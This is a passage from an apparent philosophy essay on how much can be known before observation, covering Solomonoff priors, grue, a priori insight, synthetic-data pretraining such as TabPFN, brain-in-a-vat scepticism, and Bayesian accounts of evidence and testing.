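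The prior also depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This choice has a limited effect on a string's complexity, but the limit can be arbitrarily high for badly chosen computers. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's approach but concede that for any short string and any continuation, some choice of computer makes the prior predict that continuation. They reply that the choice matters less as the string gets longer, and that we could put all our scientific knowledge in front of the string. A reasoner with no data can't lengthen the string this way because it has no scientific knowledge to add.

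Finally, no computer can use the prior exactly. Hilary Putnam found the basic argument in 1963. Suppose some program could eventually learn to predict every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down whichever digit it gives the lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable, so the program should learn it, yet the program never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2. Therefore no program can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's method does, so no program can carry it out.

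A real system could approximate the method by limiting how long each program may run, but any such approximation loses the guarantee. The usual defence of the choice of computer is that priors based on different computers converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that approximation also undermines this defence, because computable approximations to those priors do not always converge.

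### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in 1955. He defined an object as *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is therefore both green and grue. If we may infer from this that all emeralds are green, it seems we may equally infer that all emeralds are grue, which would mean that those first observed after t will be blue.

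Observing more emeralds before t won't help a reasoner choose between the two hypotheses. Both predict the same observations until then, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Anyone who expects green emeralds after t must have thought the green hypothesis more likely before seeing any emeralds.

Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only relative to the words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" has to mention a time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before t and otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and otherwise bleen, so for her the definition of "green" mentions a time. This is much the same problem as the choice of computer. In a programming language with grue and bleen as basic instructions, the program for grue emeralds would be shorter than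 the one for green emeralds. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't neutral, because what it leads us to expect depends on the language we choose for measuring simplicity.

### The case for a substantive a priori

Laurence BonJour thinks reason can do more than Hume allowed. He holds that we have *rational insight*, an ability to see directly that some claims must be true, such as that nothing is both red and green all over. BonJour, David Armstrong and John Foster each use a priori reasoning of this general kind to defend induction.

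Philosophers such as Foster and Armstrong argue that a striking regularity needs an explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, chance becomes a less and less plausible explanation, and we should infer that something about the coin makes it land that way. They then argue that the best explanation also covers the tosses we haven't seen. Foster thinks a law that held only in the places and times people have observed would be more mysterious than one without limits. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, is a priori on this view. Armstrong asked what would count as rational if such inference did not.

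This is a serious answer to Hume because it places his mistake in step 3. We can see that a sudden change in the laws of nature is possible and still have a priori grounds to think it unlikely. The answer also fits the way most people react to "grue", which seems contrived whatever language we describe it in.

Empiricists reply that Foster's argument assumes what it needs to prove. Today's tosses are equally probable whether a coin always lands heads or lands heads only until tomorrow. Foster's sense that the second coin is more mysterious therefore works as a prior, and he needs to explain why mysterious things should be rare. Perhaps they seem unlikely only because we grew up in a world with stable laws. Others argue that abduction is a form of induction, so using it to justify induction would be circular.

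Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that neural networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions. In the experiments that Sterkenburg describes, networks with random weights were much more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, which may help to explain why trained networks do well on new data. But we know that simple functions suit our data because people have looked at the data, so this evidence doesn't settle what a reasoner can expect before it has any data.

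The empiricists have the stronger argument, at least about particular facts. Even if BonJour is right that we can know a priori that regularities probably continue, we can't infer from this which regularities there are. Many philosophers have given up looking for an a priori argument for one correct prior. Colin Howson instead compared induction to deduction, arguing that Bayes' rule determines what follows from our assumptions and observations together, but that the assumptions have to come from somewhere else.

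### Expectations that animals are born with

Evolution is one possible source of these expectations. In 1941, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that Kant's a priori forms of thought are inborn structures that natural selection has fitted to the world. A foal's hooves suit the ground of the steppe before it is born, and Lorenz thought our basic expectations suit the world for the same reason. An individual has them before any experience, but the species acquired them through the experience of its ancestors, because animals whose expectations fitted the world badly left fewer descendants.

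Newborn mice are a possible example. They are born with their eyes closed, yet they can see objects and detect motion as soon as their eyes open. Before then, bursts of nerve impulses called retinal waves sweep across the retina. These waves come about once a minute and also occur in chicks, turtles, cats and rats, according to *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*. They move in random directions at first, but in the days before the eyes open they start to flow consistently in one direction (Williams, *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*). This pattern resembles *optic flow*, the way a scene streams past an animal moving forward. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who studied the waves in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, think the pattern helps set up the brain circuits that the mouse will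 later use to detect motion.

A follow-up study of the retina supports part of this account. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity maps in mouse retina* reports that the retina's map of preferred directions matured normally without visual experience. But mice that lacked one type of wave in their first week lost nearly all of their retinas' selectivity for horizontal motion. Later waves had the same bias toward one direction in these mice as in normal ones, so that bias can't explain the loss, and the researchers call the mechanism a mystery. The evidence that the waves matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that mice learn from them by rehearsing optic flow.

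If Ge and colleagues are right, the mouse's nervous system generates its own training data, and the data are useful because they resemble what past generations of mice saw as they moved forward. Lorenz's account explains how an individual can have accurate expectations without sensory data of its own, but it doesn't show that anyone can get them without input from the world, because the species received that input through births and deaths. Inborn expectations are also fallible, since natural selection fits them only to the conditions in which ancestors lived. Whether they count as knowledge depends on the theory of justification. A reliabilist might say that a mouse knows it is moving forward the first time it sees a scene stream past, while many internalists would say that it has no evidence for this.

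### Models trained on made-up data

Engineers can give a neural network a prior in a similar way. Suppose they repeatedly pick a bias at random, toss an imaginary coin with that bias, and train a network to predict the tosses. After three heads, a well-trained network will give heads a probability of about 4/5, as Laplace's rule does. A network trained only on fair imaginary coins will give 1/2. Neither network was trained on real tosses, and only the engineers' choice of imaginary coins makes one better than the other at predicting real ones.

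In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tried this with much richer data. He fed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, then fed some of the output through more random networks. This produced strings with patterns that nobody had designed. He trained networks of four sizes, built like language models, on about 20 million such strings. He then tested them on English Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which they had been trained on.

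A network that guessed at random among the 256 possible characters would need 8 bits per character. Bloem's networks did substantially better on all the real data, and larger ones did better still. The networks also beat a simple statistical model that predicted each character from up to five preceding ones, using the same stretch of text. But they did worse than that model on most of the artificial test data, and failed to master the simple task of repeating six digits in reverse.

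Bloem then trained one of his networks, already trained on artificial data, on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system. It needed about a million fewer examples to perform well than a network that started from scratch. Both ended up at about the same level, so the artificial data reduced the amount of real data the network needed but added nothing it couldn't have learned from the real data.

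The patterns that carry over from random networks to German prose must be very general. For example, a character that is common at the start of a string will probably be common later in it. The network could only estimate which letters are common in German from the few hundred characters it was given. Bloem thinks such patterns hold for almost any data that a computational process could produce, which is also Solomonoff's assumption. He chose his settings using test problems and samples of real text, so the design included some information about the real world.

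The choice of programs makes a large difference. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the output of programs in a minimal programming language. With more computing power, the networks' predictions of real data improved slowly when the programs came from a fixed prior similar to Solomonoff's, and much faster when a second network learned to choose them. Data from artificial grammars helped greatly with language and similar material but less consistently with other kinds of data, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. The networks trained on no real data, although the researchers used web text and DNA sequences to choose some settings.

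The greatest practical success so far is TabPFN, a network that fills in missing entries in tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on around 130 million artificial tables. For each table, a program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, fed random numbers in at the top, and passed them along the arrows, changing them with simple functions and decision rules and adding noise. It then picked some points in the diagram as the table's columns and one as the column to predict. Training took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

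The researchers tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows each. On the 29 that involved sorting items into categories, it took 2.8 seconds on average and beat standard methods that were allowed four hours of tuning. Scores were scaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939, while the strongest rival, CatBoost, averaged 0.752 with its standard settings and 0.822 after tuning. CatBoost still won on some datasets. A later version, TabPFN-3, outperforms all other models on a standard benchmark, according to Macinchem's *tabpfn 3 technical report* (2026).

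TabPFN depends on real data in two ways. Its designers chose the range of artificial tables to cover situations they expected in practice, and they used a separate group of real tables to select the best settings. The network also needs real examples each time anyone uses it. In the tests, it received 90% of the rows of each table with the answers filled in and predicted the answers for the other 10%. It had learned in training how columns in a table tend to be related, but if the table recorded patients, it could learn which symptoms went with which disease only from the completed rows.

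## What the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment shows

The medical records that a network like TabPFN learns from are useful only if they describe real patients. A brain in a vat has a more general version of this problem, because all its data come from a computer. The brain floats in a tank of nutrients while the computer stimulates its nerves just as a body moving around an ordinary world would. The computer also reads the signals the brain sends out, so if the brain tries to turn its head, the scene changes to match.

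The idea is much older than computers. In Rebus Community's *Skepticism*, the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi dreams that he is a butterfly, then considers whether he is really a butterfly dreaming that he is Zhuangzi. In 1641 Descartes asked how he could know that he was not dreaming, and then imagined a demon deceiving him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* suggests that philosophers now prefer the vat because dreams are arguably less vivid and coherent than waking life, and a demon's powers are mysterious.

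A brain in a vat could still prove that there is no largest prime, because the computer controls only the brain's inputs. Descartes's demon, if it could interfere with any belief, might make someone go wrong whenever she added two and three. This difference matters for knowledge of logical facts, though philosophers usually assume that the vat merely updates Descartes's example, as Wright (1992) points out in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*.

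### The sceptical argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out an argument that applies to almost any belief about the outside world. For the belief that I have hands, it goes:

1. If I know that I have hands, I also know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. But I cannot know that I'm not one.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

Premise 1 seems right because a bodiless brain has no hands, so anyone who knew she had hands could deduce that she wasn't a bodiless brain. Premise 2 seems right because the computer could give her whatever test result she would get in an ordinary world.

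The argument doesn't assume that anyone is in a vat. If it is sound, a woman with two hands doesn't know that she has them, even though she correctly believes it.

### Putnam's reply

Hilary Putnam rejected premise 2 because of his theory of how words refer to things. He had illustrated the theory in 1975 with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers resembles water but has a different chemical structure. Even if a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are alike on the inside and know no chemistry, they refer to different liquids when they say "water". Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's causal connections.

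In 1981 Hilary Putnam applied his view that words refer only to things the speaker is causally connected to. He imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, run by machinery that came into existence by chance. Nothing connects this brain to real trees or vats, not even a programmer who has seen them, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats. Perhaps it refers to whatever feature of the program causes the brain's experiences of vats. If so, when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking that it is part of the simulated scenery, which is false. The same words are also false when a person with a body thinks them. So the thought is false for anyone who was not recently put in a vat.

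The simplest version of the argument is:

1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I have not always been a brain in a vat.

If this works by thought alone, a reasoner can learn a contingent fact about her surroundings without looking at them.

Anthony Brueckner objected that the reasoner would first need to know which language she speaks. A lifelong vat brain could follow the same steps to the same sentence, which would be true in its own language, "vat-English". To know that she has ruled out the situation that worried her, the reasoner seems to need to know that she speaks English, which the sceptic doubts.

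David Christensen and others reply that she can rely on the premise "My word 'brain' refers to brains" without knowing which language she speaks, because it is true in either one. But if she may use only what holds in both languages, premise 1 looks doubtful, because by the same reasoning her word "brain" would refer to brains even if she were in a vat.

Putnam described his reasoning as neither purely empirical nor purely a priori. It draws on what we have learned about how people use words. He also complained that the sceptic takes her talk of computers and brains from the picture of the world she asks us to doubt. I think this is the best way to understand the argument, but on this reading it doesn't establish a contingent fact by thought alone.

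The argument also does not apply to a brain that was put in a vat last night. Its words still refer to the things it grew up with, so "I have hands" is now false and "I am a brain in a vat" is true. Some philosophers, including Putnam, reply that we can rule this case out because no surgeon can yet put a brain in a vat. That is reasonable, but it relies on observation rather than the theory of reference, and a sceptic will ask how we know what surgeons can do. Christensen thinks the recent version of the scenario is as powerful and plausible as the lifelong one.

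Thomas Nagel objects that Putnam only changes how the sceptic has to state her doubt. She can say that perhaps she lacks the concepts to think the truth about what she is, rather than that perhaps she is a brain in a vat. Gary Ebbs replies that anyone who accepts Putnam's theory can't make sense of facts so remote from everything she can refer to. But Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright describe the predicament using little more than logic and the concepts of thinking and referring. Even a brain in a vat would have these, so Nagel's doubt seems to survive.

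### Chalmers on simulated worlds

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) concedes that he can't rule out a lifelong simulation, but he rejects premise 1 of the sceptical argument. He thinks people in such a simulation have hands, which are made of bits.

Chalmers divides the vat hypothesis into three claims: that computation underlies the particles physicists study, that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds are also outside the physical world but interact with it. None of these claims implies that hands don't exist. Many religious people already believe something like the second, and Descartes believed something like the third. Quantum mechanics changed our idea of what chairs are made of without leading anyone to conclude that chairs don't exist.

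A vat brain in New York may believe that it is in Tucson. Chalmers replies, much as Putnam would, that its word "Tucson" refers to a virtual Tucson inside the computer, and that the belief is true if its simulated body is there. His answer is different when the brain has a different history:

| Situation | Beliefs about the past | Beliefs about present surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The brain has always been connected to a simulation of a whole world | Mostly true | Mostly true |
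| The brain was connected yesterday, after an ordinary life | Mostly true | Mostly false |
| The brain, its memories and the simulation all began yesterday | Mostly false | Mostly true |

Even in the lifelong case, the answer holds only if simulated space counts as space. Terry Horgan denies that it does. *The Simulation Hypothesis* describes an exchange in which he argues that a simulation doesn't meet the conditions for our spatial words to refer to it. Chalmers thinks this judgement comes from Horgan's theory and not from any clear intuition.

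The simulation must also be large enough. Eric Schwitzgebel imagines one containing a single city, where travellers vanish at the edge and return with false memories. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco would have to come from a detailed model of San Francisco, so the simulation would need to cover far more than one city. This makes small simulations harder to build but doesn't rule them out. Chalmers claims only to have answered the sceptic who says we might be wrong about almost everything.

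### The reliabilist answer

Reliabilists hold that a person can learn from her senses without first proving that they are reliable. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* compares Norma, who is walking around a park, with Vicki, a brain in a vat whose experiences are identical. Norma's perception is reliable, so she can know that there is a tree in front of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* attributes to Alvin Goldman a version of the view on which she only needs to be able to tell the tree from relevant alternatives, which don't include being a brain in a vat.

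This explains how knowledge of the world is possible, but it doesn't give anyone a way to tell whether she is Norma or Vicki. Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that the reliability of a process typically depends on contingent facts that the believer can't discover by reflection alone. Her justification therefore depends partly on luck.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because Vicki responds to her experiences exactly as Norma does and seems just as justified. Some reliabilists reply that Vicki is rational but not justified. Goldman at times proposed that a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable in the actual world, wherever the believer lives. That makes Vicki justified, provided that the actual world is not a vat world. Graham rejects the proposal using an example Goldman published, in which aliens detect "clairvoyance waves" as reliably as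 we detect light. The aliens' beliefs seem justified even though clairvoyance doesn't work in the actual world.

### Whether the ordinary world is the better explanation

In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) argues that we have good reason to reject the vat hypothesis because it explains our experience badly. If the hypothesis is only that a computer is stimulating a brain, almost any experience is possible. Huemer had a computer fill a grid of a million pixels with random colours 200 times, and every image looked like static. If all sequences of experience were equally likely, a brain in a vat would see static its whole life.

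Huemer thinks very few of the possible set-ups would produce an ordinary life. A sceptic can answer that scientists would choose the experiences for a purpose, but that purpose might be to give the brain pleasure, or to make art or comedy. To simulate an ordinary life, the scientists would also need equipment that never failed and software without noticeable bugs.

He gives no figure, but suppose one vat set-up in a thousand would simulate an ordinary life, while nearly every embodied person has one. If a woman with an ordinary life starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the vat hypothesis to about 0.1%. The sceptic could specify that the scientists want to simulate an ordinary life and can do it perfectly. This version predicts the woman's experiences as well as the ordinary-world hypothesis does, so they no longer count against it. But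 it covers only a thousandth of the original vat hypothesis, so its prior probability is a thousand times lower and its final probability is still about 0.1%.

The calculation depends on priors the woman has before any experience. Huemer admits that the principle of indifference can give conflicting answers. If a 100-mile trip took between one and two hours, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are. He prefers 2/3, because speed explains duration, and argues that every natural way of applying the principle to the vat favours the ordinary world. Yet our ideas about what scientists want and how often software fails come from our experience of people and programs. If we are in a vat, those ideas may be a poor guide to the world outside it. *The abductivist reply to skepticism* finds that most arguments of this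 kind fail, and that the ones that can avoid the usual objections appeal to a priori reasons. Huemer's answer therefore depends on how well a priori probabilities can be justified.

Evidence about our own world might make it more likely that we are in a simulation. Chalmers suggests giving at least a 10% chance to the claim that conscious, humanlike simulated beings are possible, and 10% to the claim that others will create many of them. If the two are independent, there is at least a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doesn't take the possibility seriously. He suspects that consciousness depends on biology, and argues that anyone who thinks she may be in a simulation should also distrust the memories and background knowledge that led her to think so. Chalmers replies that she doesn't have to distrust them if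 most beliefs in a simulation are true.

No answer has majority support. In PhilPapers' 2020 survey *Response to external-world skepticism*, which had 931 respondents, about 23% favoured a pragmatic response, 22% the appeal to better explanations, 19% the family of views that includes reliabilism, and 8% answers like Putnam's.

### What a vat brain can learn from its inputs

A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat can learn a great deal, whichever answer is right. Suppose it seems to drop a stone from a 20-metre tower, and its watch shows that the fall takes about two seconds. After trying other heights, it infers that the distance fallen increases with the square of the time, and predicts that a 45-metre fall will take about three seconds. It then seems to climb a 45-metre tower and drop another stone, and the watch shows three seconds.

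This is correct as a prediction about the brain's own experience, whatever "stone" and "watch" refer to. The brain has the same inductive grounds for it as a physicist with a body. Someone might change the program tomorrow, but as Hume pointed out, the course of nature might change too.

The truth of the brain's belief that it is holding a stone depends on what "stone" refers to. If it refers to the part of the computation that causes the brain's experiences of stones, as Chalmers thinks, the belief is true. If the word could somehow refer to stones outside the computer, the belief would be false. If it refers to nothing, the belief isn't true either. Dropping more stones won't help the brain decide between these, because its inputs would be the same in each case. The inputs carry information about the program's regularities, but if a perfect simulation and an ordinary world would make every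 input equally probable, they carry none about which of the two is their source.

The thought experiment therefore tests whether sensory input can justify beliefs about its source. It does not show what a mind could learn without such input, because the brain in the vat needed its inputs to discover how stones fall.

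## What observation and testing add to reasoning

The brain in the vat could learn how stones fall because its inputs would have been different if stones fell differently. All evidence for contingent claims has this feature. An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false, and the strength of the support depends on how much more likely it is.

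### Likelihood ratios

Suppose a farmer knows that there is water under exactly one of her two fields. She has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. She hires a surveyor whose instrument picks the right field 80% of the time, and it points to the north field. That result had an 80% chance of occurring if the water is in the north and a 20% chance if it is in the south. The *likelihood ratio* is the first number divided by the second, which is 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says

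new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so even odds become 4 to 1, and the probability that the water is in the north rises to 4/5.

If the instrument pointed north 80% of the time wherever the water was, the ratio would be 1 and the reading would not change the odds. A second survey that also points north would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, but only if its errors are independent of the first survey's. If a buried pipe causes the same false reading every time, repeating the survey adds almost nothing.

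The 80% figure is also a contingent fact, which people learned by drilling at sites chosen from earlier surveys. The farmer has to assume that the instrument still works as it used to, so she relies on induction and faces Hume's problem of how to justify it. Although she can do the multiplication in her head, she needed the instrument to get the reading.

### Why nobody can plan to be persuaded

Before the survey, the farmer knows that she will end up 80% confident in one of the fields, but she can't predict which. Her probability for the north field is equally likely to rise to 80% or fall to 20%, and the average of these is the 50% she started with. This holds for any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E:

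P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A reasoner's prior probability must equal the average of her two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is.

Suppose instead that old maps had already made her 90% sure of the north field. The survey then has a 74% chance of pointing north, which would raise her probability to about 97%, and a 26% chance of pointing south, which would lower it to about 69%. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, so the average of her possible new probabilities is still 90%.

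Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee complained in 1631 that judges counted a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but also a virtuous one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. They likewise took both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. But if a wicked life makes guilt more probable, a virtuous life must make it less probable. Since the judges inferred guilt from either, learning how the accused had lived could not change their minds and so was not evidence.

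A reasoner can choose an experiment that is likely to change her beliefs a great deal, but she can't choose which way they will change. Someone else can choose that for her if she doesn't know how he selects the evidence she sees. For example, a surveyor who takes ten readings and reports only those that point north will mislead a farmer who thinks she has seen all ten.

### The value of free evidence

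In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the payoff a rational person expects from a decision. Suppose the farmer can afford one well, which is worth 1 if she finds water and 0 if she doesn't. She expects 0.5 if she digs without a survey and 0.8 if she follows the survey. The table gives the chance that she gets each survey result *and* finds water.

| Choice | Survey points north | Survey points south | Total |
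|---|---|---|---|
| Dig in the north field | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dig in the south field | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Without the survey, she has to choose one row and take its total. With the survey, she can choose the better row in each column, for a total of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof, which rests on the fact that the best entries in each column never add up to less than the best single row. The two totals are equal only if one row is at least as good as the others in every column. The farmer with the old maps is in that position. Even if the survey points south, she will still think north more likely and dig there, so the survey is worth nothing to her.

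Good was answering a question from A. J. Ayer. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, then a probability based on little evidence is as correct as one based on a lot, and Ayer asked why we should prefer the second. Frank Ramsey had found a similar proof in the 1920s but never published it, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Good added that looking up records one already has counts as making an observation. The astronomer in the windowless room should therefore read all her notebooks, if she gives up nothing by doing so.

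The theorem depends on several conditions, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out:

- The evidence is free.
- Getting it doesn't change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
- The reasoner is certain that she will revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. A prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes should not want to observe anything.
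- She works out the value of an option without treating her own choice as evidence about the state of the world.

The last condition rules out *evidential decision theory*, which ranks options by how good the news of having chosen them would be. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that contains $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. If the predictor offers a free look inside the closed box, a follower of evidential decision theory will refuse, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

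Other conditions are easier to relax. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes something more probable but not certain. Skyrms extended it further, to any change of belief that the reasoner trusts in advance. She trusts a change if, on the supposition that she will end up giving a claim some probability, she gives it that probability now. This covers someone who is only going to sit and think. So thinking, when it is free, is worth having for the same reason as free observation. But the farmer cannot learn where to dig just by thinking, because none of her thoughts depend on where the water is.

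### Intervening to find causes

Observation alone is often not enough to establish what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may like the games, or something else, such as bullying, may lead to both. All of these explanations predict the same correlation, so observing more children in the same way would do little to show which is right.

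Suppose that the games have no effect on aggression. Half the children are bullied, and 80% of the bullied children play the games, compared with 20% of the others, so most players are bullied children. Being bullied also makes children more aggressive: 60% of bullied children are aggressive, compared with 20% of the others. As a result, 52% of players are aggressive, compared with 28% of the children who don't play.

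Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each child to decide who plays. Bullying no longer affects who plays, so about half the children in each group will be bullied and about 40% of each group will be aggressive. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation to distinguish the two situations. P(aggressive | plays), the proportion among children who happen to play, is 52%. P(aggressive | do(plays)), the proportion if someone makes the children play, is 40%.

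Without an experiment, the researcher could have compared bullied players only with bullied non-players, and she would have found no difference. But she would have had to suspect bullying and measure it. Assigning people to groups by coin flip also balances causes that nobody has thought of, apart from chance differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups grow. Physicists can often isolate a variable more directly. To find out whether heavier stones fall faster, they can drop two stones of the same size and shape but different weights from the same height.

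### Tests that a theory could fail

Karl Popper thought a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observations. His favourite example was general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that light passing the edge of the sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a result near Newton's figure would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which seemed to him able to explain any behaviour, much as the judges in Friedrich Spee's account of witch trials could interpret anything a defendant did as a sign of guilt.

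Popper denied that passing a risky test makes a theory more probable, and said only that the theory had survived. Bayes' rule explains more naturally why risky predictions are worth making. When a theory predicts a result that would be very surprising if the theory were false, the likelihood ratio is high, so observing the result strongly supports the theory.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defines a severe test as one that a claim would probably have failed if it were false. She applies this to the whole procedure, not just the result. Suppose a company tests 20 useless supplements, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work. The chance that at least one will seem to work is about 64%. If the company advertises the one that did, its claim has not passed a severe test, because the procedure was likely to produce an apparent success even though every supplement was useless. If the company tests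 that supplement again on new patients, a useless supplement has only a 5% chance of passing.

Mayo rejects the practice of giving hypotheses probabilities, but a Bayesian can reach a similar conclusion here. Suppose that 1% of supplements work, and that a trial gives a positive result for 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. A positive result then raises the probability that a supplement works from 1% to only about 14%. The disagreement matters more when nobody has a good basis for the initial 1%.

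### Which assumption a failed test refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, we can deduce only that at least one of these is false. In the nineteenth century, the theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that physicists might instead have been wrong about how water acts on the particles, and that they could have built a particle theory that fitted the result if they had wanted to.

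Astronomers faced such a choice when Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. But Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and general relativity later explained the orbit.

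Probabilities can help scientists decide which assumption to doubt when a prediction fails. Suppose an astronomer in the 1840s was 90% sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 60% sure that there were only seven planets. The observed orbit of Uranus rules out the combination of both. If the other combinations predict the orbit equally well, her probability for Newton's theory falls only to 78%, while her probability for seven planets falls to 13%. She should look for another planet first. Someone with different priors would reach different probabilities, so this doesn't refute Duhem, but it shows how scientists can choose what to investigate after a failed prediction. They can also test the suspect assumption separately, as astronomers did by pointing a telescope at the place where Neptune should be.

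### Whether logic answers to experience

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended Duhem's argument to everything we believe. He compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience surprises us, we have to change some belief, but we have some choice about which. A woman who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when she goes there, would normally give up the belief. She could keep it by deciding that she is hallucinating, or even by changing the laws of logic. Some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between that change and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

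If he is right, logical facts are only the ones we are most reluctant to revise, and every belief depends at least partly on experience for its justification.

Rationalists can accept that we might revise our logic and still reject this conclusion. *Making Exceptions* (2021) points out that the conclusion follows only if experience can never defeat an a priori justification, and finds no general reason to believe that it can't. The taxpayer who gave up his own sum when a calculator disagreed had an a priori justification until then. Some revisions of basic principles also do not depend on experience. Frege, for example, gave up his principle about sets because Russell derived a contradiction from it.

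Jerrold Katz argued that Quine's position undermines itself. Roughly, a person who revises a belief because it conflicts with her experience relies on the principle that her beliefs should not contradict one another. If she may give up that principle too, she no longer has a reason to revise anything. Chase (2012) replies in *The logic of quinean revisability* that there are coherent formal systems that meet Quine's requirements. This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it doesn't show that experience justifies logic. A reasoner has to deduce something from a theory to notice that an observation conflicts with it, so she needs some logic before any observation can count against anything. This favours the rationalists, at least about elementary logic.

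### Support for theories that nobody can test

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, is very hard to test. Its most distinctive effects may appear only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. Many physicists have trusted it anyway, and the philosopher Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that they could have good reasons. He gave three:

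- Physicists have looked hard for other theories that do the same job and have not found any.
- Earlier theories in the same tradition succeeded when physicists finally tested them. They predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012.
- The theory turned out to explain things that its inventors had not designed it to explain.

Dawid later worked with Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger to put the first argument in Bayesian form. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few possible rivals or many. If it has a 50% chance of being true when there are few and a 1% chance when there are many, its overall probability is about 26%. Now suppose a long search is four times as likely to find no rival when there are few. If the search finds none, the probability that there are few rises to 80%, and the probability that the theory is true rises to about 40%.

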